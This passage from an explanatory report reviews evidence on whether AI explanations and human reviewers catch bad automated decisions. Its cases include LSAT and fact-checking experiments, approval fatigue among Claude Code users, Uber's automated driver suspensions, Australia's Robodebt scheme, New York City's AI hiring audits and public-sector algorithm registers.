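| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not establish their conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the AI's full reasoning did as well overall as those who saw both arguments, and even people who saw a one-sided argument did better than those who saw the answer alone. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so differences of this size could be chance. The two-sided format would still be worth testing on loans. A reviewer in Maria's case would see both the strongest reasons to refuse her and the strongest reasons to think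 the refusal was a mistake.

### Explanations that make checking easier

The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 university students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that six in ten of those answers were right. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%.

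These explanations both informed and persuaded people. Students who received them followed the AI's correct answers 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for students without explanations. When the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%, but still failed to correct more than half of its errors. They also did better than the AI alone, while students given explanations by human experts did not.

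Explanations made no such difference when people solved visual puzzles. In an experiment with 100 students, those shown AI answers got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and neither written explanations nor highlighted images significantly improved accuracy. In a smaller test, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

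The results probably differ because a reader can check a verbal argument step by step against a written question, but has to turn a verbal account of a picture puzzle back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, but note that the models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the two tasks. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the LSAT gain is uncertain.

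If that reason is correct, a bank should give its reviewers claims they can check. A reviewer can confirm Maria's two missed payments in her credit file within a minute, but has no way to check a statement that her "overall profile" resembles those of riskier borrowers. Confirming the payments still shows only that the data are correct, not that the model weighted them sensibly.

Reviewers also need the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with 208 people recruited online, participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had an explanation. This finding reflects their opinion and doesn't show that the evidence made them more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations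 with links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, although few participants read the sources. A bank could make reviewers more likely to read the source by displaying Maria's payslip next to the income figure, so they don't have to search for it.

Raees and Papangelis report that people rely less on wrong advice when a correct answer is clearly worth the effort of checking. In the studies they reviewed, a second opinion or a step that made people think before accepting advice improved how they relied on it, whereas showing feature attributions or similar cases had no effect. Such steps take time. If a reviewer who reaches her own decision first needs seven minutes per account instead of five, the payments company's team can handle about 285 accounts a day instead of 400.

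The same explanation can also affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments, one with 146 people deciding on loans and one with 96 deciding on job applications. When the AI was right, people were more accurate with explanations that showed which inputs mattered in the case than with a set of rules. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the case-level explanation, compared with the rules, reduced copying of the AI's answer from about 28% to 11% among people who dislike effortful thinking, but increased it from 17% to about 24% among those who enjoy it. That result comes from only 133 decisions, too few to justify choosing explanations by personality. The analysis also left out people who saw no explanation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

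Explanations may also change which mistakes people make. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a parole experiment in which explanations based on fairness criteria made participants' decisions fairer on several measures, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. The researchers could not explain this result. It is useful to organisations worried about bias, but fairness criteria can conflict, so someone has to choose which ones the explanations promote.

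### Feeling informed

An explanation can make people feel they understand a system without making them better at judging its output. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, 83% of the time, although a separate model wrote it after the AI answered, and rated the AI's own reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time. Those who found the AI's reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, while those who found it unhelpful judged 66.7% correctly.

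Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how explanations affect people's decisions in an experiment with 200 participants. Participants guessed whether cars cost more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw feature attributions. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found the AI more transparent tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held either belief more strongly were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

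Only the effect on perceived transparency comes directly from random assignment. The other links are correlations, so people who were easily swayed may have formed a better opinion of the AI for some other reason. The direct correlation between receiving explanations and being misled was 0.105, too small to rule out chance. The AI was also wrong half the time, by design. The experiment suggests how explanations could mislead people but doesn't show that these did.

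The finding about responsibility still matters for organisations that keep a reviewer so that someone is accountable. An explanation that leads the reviewer to see the decision as the AI's weakens one of the reasons for employing her. Organisations should not judge their explanations by whether reviewers say they like them.

### The refused applicant

None of these experiments tested how people respond to an AI's decision about themselves. Maria knows her circumstances better than any reviewer, sees one decision instead of hundreds and badly wants a different answer. She might notice a wrong income figure that a reviewer would miss, but she might also dispute a correct refusal. There is much less evidence about people in her position, and it is mostly indirect.

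Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Martens and others, in which a language model turned a predictive model's feature attributions into short narratives. Members of the public generally understood the predictive model's reasoning much better from the narratives than from the raw attributions, but they didn't agree with it more often. Readable text can therefore inform people without persuading them if it is based on what the model actually did.

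People have difficulty telling when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which participants who saw one AI response at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. A refused applicant also sees just one explanation. Suppose the bank's model really refused Maria because of her postcode, but her letter gives her eight months in the job as the reason. She can confirm the eight months, so the letter looks correct. She might then wait another 16 months before reapplying and be refused again. To expose the false reason, someone with access to the model would have to change the job length in her application and see whether the score changed.

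A true but incomplete reason can also mislead someone. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests, gives the example of a benefit claimant who hears only one of three reasons for a refusal. She may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again, losing time and money. The paper recommends giving claimants every reason for a benefit decision or telling them that there are others. Its simulated readers were language models, so it cannot show how often people would make this mistake.

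An explanation that helps Maria get a loan next year may not help her challenge this refusal. The counterfactual amounts to advice to stay in her job, which assumes the bank was right. To appeal, she needs to know what data the bank used and its grounds for refusing her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds that people can challenge a decision only if the law and the organisation give them a way to do so. If an employee made the final decision, the applicant also needs to understand how that person used the AI's recommendation.

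Good reasons might even discourage justified appeals. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an earlier finding that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask a chatbot follow-up questions. Appealing against a refused benefit is very different from questioning a chatbot, but the risk is similar, because someone who feels she has had an answer may stop looking for mistakes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper, argues that agencies should give their actual reasons, not a justification designed to discourage appeals. It also proposes that the system explaining a decision tell claimants how and by when to appeal, and which evidence would strengthen their case. This proposal would be a good subject for a trial.

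A trial with refused applicants would need to separate persuading from informing, as the best experiments with reviewers do. Imagine that researchers send realistic refusals to three groups of 1,000 volunteers. In each group, half the refusals are correct and half contain an error. The results might look like this:

| Invented results | No reasons | Persuasive letter | Informative letter |
|---|---|---|---|
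| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Total appeals | 400 | 200 | 425 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody challenges | 300 | 400 | 150 |

An organisation that counted only appeals would choose the persuasive letter, which halves appeals but leaves the most mistakes uncorrected. Counting only how many people accept a decision would mislead in the same way, because acceptance is a good result only if the decision was right.

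The researchers could test understanding by asking volunteers to predict the outcome of a slightly different application. They could put a wrong income figure in some letters to test whether volunteers spot errors. They could also give some volunteers a false but plausible reason and measure how many appeal on the wrong grounds. A bank could run part of this test on its real refusals by having experts decide a random sample again, then comparing how often the wrongly and rightly refused applicants had appealed.

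## Override records and case reports from deployed systems

Evidence from deployed systems reflects pressures that are absent from experiments with volunteers, such as backlogs and the risk that someone will lose a job or a home because of a decision. It consists mainly of override records, which count how often people changed or refused what a system proposed, and case reports, in which a regulator, court or inquiry reconstructs what went wrong.

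### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic published the figure in August 2026, when it switched several plans to a mode in which a classifier judges the commands instead of the user.

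Most of the commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so careful users would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic therefore also tested whether people stop dangerous commands. The software company Hyrax reports that testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such lapses to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

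The override rate alone would not have revealed the problem. Suppose users receive 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and refuse 2,986 harmless ones because they want something done differently.

| Invented example | Users catch 14% of dangerous commands | Users catch 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 14 | 89 |
| Harmless commands refused | 2,986 | 2,986 |
| Override rate | 3.0% | 3.1% |
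| Dangerous commands that run | 86 | 11 |

The second group of users is far better at the job, but its override rate is almost identical.

A high override rate is no more reliable as a sign that reviewers catch mistakes. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans in which the agent sets out what it intends to do. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That may be true, but a developer can also reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind. If ten plans in every 100 contained a serious mistake, at least 29 of the 39 rejected plans would not contain one, and all ten faulty plans could still be among the 61 accepted.

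Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since it also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The test also suited a classifier, because it is often easier to tell whether a command is dangerous than whether a family deserves an exception to a benefit rule. The results are a good reason to stop asking people to approve long runs of routine commands, but they do little to justify replacing a benefits caseworker with a classifier.

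### Records from banks and public services

Records from other fields often leave out the most important cases. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview study from a German research institute, describes how banks there sort loan applications. Software marks each one green, red or yellow. Green normally means approval and red means refusal. For yellow cases, a risk analyst examines the finances and makes the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the scores but are not authorized to change a green or red result.

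Suppose a bank marks 250 applications red and refuses them without showing them to its analysts. It marks another 150 yellow, and the analysts approve half of these. If 50 of the red refusals were mistakes, the records of the analysts' decisions would not show them, even though the yellow approvals would look like active human judgement.

Staff do sometimes save an application that would otherwise be refused. One adviser told HIIG that he had assumed parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until a caseworker told him to process their application manually. If he had not asked, the bank's records would have shown an ordinary refusal. The study relied on interviews, so it cannot show how often this happens. HIIG also found that most of the banks' software used fixed rules, but some employees did not know whether theirs used rules or AI.

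Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has not published enough data to calculate an override rate for its benefit advances model. The median delay of one day for flagged requests that staff approve includes both the time a file spends waiting and the time someone spends reading it.

Even complete records would not show whether the reviewers were right. If a judge overrules a low risk score and keeps a defendant in custody, nobody finds out whether he would have offended if released. If an insurer's doctor confirms a proposed refusal, a successful appeal may reveal a mistake, but many patients never appeal.

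### Uber's automatic suspensions

In 2020, a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint concerned what Uber told drivers, where it sent their data and how it cut them off from its platform. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator led the investigation. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

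In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber another €824,990,000 over its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which cover incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The authority found that Uber had made these decisions without human involvement, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the practices.

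Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, says drivers could be suspended for fraud if software flagged them for taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. A closed road or a passenger's request could also explain a detour, and a reviewer could have asked the driver about it before cutting off his income.

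Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent removals for low ratings. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The company also said in a statement that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

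The figure of 126 covers one reason for removal in one year. It excludes temporary suspensions, which may have affected many more people. The Dutch authority has not published the total number of people affected, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The authority also did not base the fine on the number of drivers. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and this one is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion.

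Uber has appealed, and there is no final court ruling. The dispute over permanent removals is partly factual, and good review logs could help settle it. Uber's denial would be much more convincing if the company could produce a record of who examined each of the 126 drivers' files, what they saw and why they agreed to the removal. A record showing only that an employee had confirmed each removal would be less convincing, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber on token review in 2023.

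The authority did not need to prove that any suspension was mistaken, because Article 22 can prohibit an automated decision even if it is correct. Its findings are therefore evidence that review was missing, but they do not show how many innocent drivers a reviewer would have helped. The fine came six years after the complaint and does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

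### Robodebt and the shortage of reviewers

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation responds to a shortage of reviewers by removing human review. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits and recovered overpayments, looked for overpayments by comparing the income recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, investigated the scheme and reported in 2023. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview.

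Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of figures was only a reason to look further. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. But DHS had found 866,857 possible overpayments for the three financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13, which staff would have needed about 43 years to review at 20,000 a year.

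Under Robodebt, software instead sent recipients notices to explain the mismatch online. If they did not respond or could not explain it, the software could calculate a debt without an officer investigating. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. In September 2016, after a limited release to around 1,000 recipients, DHS began sending 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of people its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

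A footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives the number of reviews in each phase of the scheme.

| Phase | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Before Robodebt | About 20,000 a year |
| Robodebt before 2017 | 220,439 |
| Second programme, from early 2017 | 681,292 |
| Third programme, from October 2018 | 247,459 |

The three Robodebt figures add up to about 1.15 million. The word "review" had once meant an officer's investigation, but by then it often meant a letter and a calculation. About 81% of the Robodebt reviews took place after the start of 2017, when newspapers had already reported many demonstrably wrong debts.

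### Dividing a year's pay by 26

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office data often covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), DHS spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's income in each one.

Suppose Priya is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earns A$1,000 in each of the next 13. She claims a benefit only while unemployed and correctly declares no income. The software divides her A$13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, each of her 13 payments looks A$200 too high. She gets a bill for A$2,600, plus a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. The benefit rule in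 this example is invented, but the averaging works as it did in Robodebt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. Many benefit recipients did not, because they worked irregular hours or only part of the year.

DHS had early warning of the problem from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Royal Commission's conclusion that, at full scale, 60% of the planned cases could be expected to produce probably inaccurate debts. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. These percentages are not measured error rates, because some of the people did owe money and nobody had established the correct amount in each case.

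Robodebt was opaque even though its calculation, a division by 26, was simple. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. When people went online and confirmed their annual income, which was often correct, DHS did not warn them that it would use the figure to calculate a debt. DHS left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. It expected them to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

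An interpretable method is therefore little protection if the organisation does not disclose it to the people affected. A sentence such as "We have assumed that you earned A$500 in every fortnight" would have let Priya see the mistake. She would still have lacked the payslips, but she would have known what to dispute.

### Three years of ineffective corrections

By January 2017, welfare groups and journalists had publicly described the averaging error, but DHS continued to raise debts from averages until November 2019. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. Officials left averaging out of their proposal to Cabinet.

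The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017. Officials gave his office a misleading account of the legal advice, and he reported that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

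Some people appealed successfully to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members set aside their debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. DHS complied with each decision and did not appeal, but it kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily find out that the argument had succeeded.

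DHS tried to end a Federal Court case in 2019 in a similar way, by recalculating the applicant's debt as zero. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. He advised in September that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages. It then settled a second case, in which the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

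The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026, a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had expected. Recipients had fallen into severe debt or gone without food, and some had died by suicide.

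Overturning individual debts without changing the averaging method helped Robodebt continue. Each reversal was right for the person concerned, but it removed a case that might have forced DHS to defend the method in court. An organisation should therefore record the reason for each override and look for reasons that recur. If reviewers keep reversing decisions because of the same rule, the organisation should suspend that rule while it investigates.

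DHS in effect capped the system during the limited release, when it dealt with only around 1,000 recipients, but lifted the cap without properly evaluating the pilot. If DHS had kept the cap, far fewer people would have received an averaged debt while the department investigated. The scheme also still needed staff, because the online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. HMRC's staff similarly had to take thousands of calls later about suspended Child Benefit.

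The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. It did not recommend that a person approve every automated decision, which is reasonable because the people already involved had failed to correct the method.

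### Staff without the means to correct errors

DHS also ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015. Staff handled the cases but still used tax office data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond, so human involvement did not remove the flaw. After the online system began, a whistleblower said that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. A media statement called these claims incorrect, but the Royal Commission disagreed, noting that DHS itself had recognised the need for a manual check.

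Civil servants reviewed flagged applications throughout the Dutch childcare benefits affair, but they did not know why an application's score was high. Without that information, a cautious civil servant could easily treat the flag itself as evidence.

Extra time would have made little difference to the Dutch reviewers, who needed the reasons for the score, or to the Australian officers, who needed permission to use the evidence and a lawful way to calculate income. Claude Code's users, by contrast, can read each command and have full authority to refuse it, but they face so many requests that they stop looking carefully. Fewer requests would probably help them more than better information. An organisation that finds its reviewers approving bad decisions should therefore work out what they lack before it hires more of them.

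### Inferring frequency from failures

Inquiries can reveal things that no override record contains. The Robodebt Royal Commission used emails, legal advice and testimony to trace how a warning from 2014 disappeared before the proposal reached Cabinet. A single case can also disprove a general claim, such as the claim that a right of appeal is enough to make automated decisions safe. Under Robodebt, people won their appeals and DHS continued to use the method.

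Case reports cannot show how common such failures are. Systems that work well do not prompt public inquiries, so successes are missing from the evidence. Many failures are missing too, because people may not know that software made a decision about them or may lack the means to challenge it. The case against Uber began with drivers who found an organisation willing to complain for them. Ten documented failures would mean that half of 20 comparable systems had failed, but only 0.1% of 10,000, and the reports do not establish how many such systems exist.

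The harm from Robodebt is also hard to attribute to any single change, because the scheme removed the officers' investigation, made recipients prove their past earnings, applied averages automatically and went back several years, all at once. Averaging could produce false debts even in the manual version, when staff handled the cases. But at 20,000 files a year, staff would have reached only a small fraction of the people the software pursued.

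## Audits and surveys of explanation duties in practice

To find out how often organisations comply with explanation duties, researchers and public auditors have searched company websites, made test calls to a city hotline and compared government registers.

A duty to explain can have four results, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. An organisation may issue a notice, the notice may be accurate and specific, someone may use it to get a wrong decision corrected, and the organisation may change its model or stop automating rather than explain what it does. Anyone can look for a notice online, but checking its accuracy usually requires access to the model. Corrections appear mainly in an organisation's own files, and an organisation can drop a model without telling anyone.

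### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to software that scores, ranks or filters candidates for jobs and promotions. Each year, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results for people of different sexes and races, and must publish a summary of the audit. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The law does not give rejected candidates a right to know why they were rejected. It also allows employers to keep using a tool that did badly in its audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

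For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 university students to look for these documents as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

| Employers searched | Number | Published a bias audit | Published a notice |
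|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them used a tool that the law covers. If 20 of the 267 employers with open jobs used one, 14 published audits would mean 70% had complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 7%. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing document does not show whether an employer broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. Some employers may also have emailed their notices to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply.

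The documents were hard to find even when they existed. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Some of the "notices" they found were statements that the employer did not use such tools or did not rely on them alone, although relying on a tool only in part does not by itself exempt an employer from the law.

The notices were also vague. Only three mentioned the types of data the employer collected and used. None of the audit reports explained its results well enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. The search took place only a few months after the law took effect, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

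### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. The law does not cover all such software, so the compliance rate is again unknown.

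The main statistic in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below that level.

Missing data make the ratios less informative than they look. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Without those 50, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.2.

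Gerchick and her co-authors did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Under the extreme assumption that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 28% under the assumption that they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants.

Other weaknesses came from the data auditors used. The law lets an auditor pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit with little or no data on its own candidates. An auditor may also use test data if there are too few real cases. In one audit, the auditor used a random number generator to score invented applicants, so the results could not show how the tool treats applicants.

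Some omissions did break the rules. Employers must disclose when they first used a tool, but the researchers could not find this date in 86% of the audits. Audits are also required every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, and some may have hidden or removed a report. A few organisations replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

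The published audits may also be the favourable ones. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Auditors told a related research team that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. A lawyer might well recommend withholding them, since a bad result could help a candidate sue for discrimination, while the city can fine an employer at most $1,500 per violation per day for not publishing.

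### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an assessment of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers.

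The auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and staff misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were complying. To complain, a candidate would have had to suspect that software had assessed her, find out that the law existed, and reach the department through the hotline.

The auditors also repeated the department's review of the published audits of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. This comparison is more informative than a search of websites because both teams examined the same material. It shows that a careful reader could have found many of the problems. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.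 The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

### How employers stay outside the rule

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test.

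*Null Compliance* reports that 26 of the employers contacted for the study replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Many may have been right, but two employers can use an identical model and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Fisher Phillips, another law firm for employers, says that an employer whose managers play the predominant role in the decision can properly say the law does not cover it.

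A law can reasonably encourage managers to weigh other evidence more heavily than the software's ranking, since this changes how the employer hires. But when duties depend on the degree of automation, an employer whose manager approves the ranking in a few seconds can also avoid publishing an audit or a notice, even though its hiring hasn't changed. Researchers can't tell the two employers apart from outside, so token review makes compliance harder to study by removing the documents they would look for.

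Some employers have stopped using the tools. One employer that replied to the researchers said it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. These cases are the clearest sign that an explanation duty can change what organisations do, but they involve only a handful of firms.

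It is also unclear whether candidates gained anything when employers replaced audited software with human recruiters. A recruiter can ask about a gap in someone's career but may be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish audits of their human recruiters. The switch does not necessarily make hiring decisions easier to understand.

### Registers of public-sector algorithms

Governments have tried to explain their systems to the general public through algorithm registers, which are online lists of the software that public bodies use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) covers 8,368 records, including 3,611 from the United States, 1,507 from the Netherlands and 133 from the United Kingdom. It defines completeness by both which questions a register contains and how many of them public bodies answer.

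A comparison of national registers and international databases found that all of them gave each system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the American register had a field for how to appeal, and agencies often left it empty. Only the Dutch and American registers covered risks. The American register was the broadest, with 21 of the 23 kinds of information in the comparison, but on average agencies had filled in only 54.9% of its fields. Argentina's register was completely filled in, but it had just five fields.

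British departments filled in almost every part of the form, but a completed form can still explain very little. DWP, for example, withheld key details from its record of its benefit advances model. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the British system with China's, notes that British public bodies describe their own systems and no regulator reviews the entries. An error could therefore go unnoticed for years.

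In Canada's register, 44% of the systems were still in development, while 91% of those in the Dutch register were in operation. Canada's early publication gives people a chance to object before a system affects anyone, but it also means that the number of entries overstates how many working systems the Canadian government has disclosed.

A register can also miss systems altogether. Das and Guha compared national registers with a separate European database of public-sector technology. They could match only nine of the database's 168 Dutch systems to entries in the Dutch register, and six of its 135 British systems to entries in the British one. The rest were not necessarily missing, because some systems probably appeared in both places under different names and the two sources define AI differently. Still, a citizen who consults only the national register may get a very partial picture.

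According to City & State (2026), a state audit drew attention to New York City's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That count can't show how many tools the agencies left out.

The Netherlands has the best evidence on what registers achieve. Dutch public bodies do not yet have to register their algorithms, according to NL Digital Government, but the national Algorithm Register grew by 40% between July 2025 and June 2026, from 1,034 descriptions to 1,450. The number of participating organisations rose by only 9%, from 471 to 513, so most of the growth probably came from organisations that had already joined.

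Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, studied how the register works in practice. According to the summary by Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing when she collected her data, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Regulators and campaign groups told her that the information was of limited use to them. This counts against the register more than low visitor numbers would, because these groups are the readers most likely to use a disclosure to bring a challenge.

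Nieuwenhuizen also found that the register had a benefit inside public bodies, because officials who completed an entry had to consider whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She concludes that the register is a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. Considering these questions could lead an organisation to improve or abandon a bad system, but an official can also think hard about a fraud model and leave it unchanged.

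Public bodies also choose which systems to disclose. Peljto and colleagues cite earlier research on the first city registers, which Amsterdam and Helsinki opened in 2020. It found that the registers mostly covered uncontroversial uses and left out sensitive ones such as detecting welfare fraud and predicting crime. The people with the most reason to want an explanation would therefore have found nothing about the systems that affected them.

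### Direct requests and platforms' reasons

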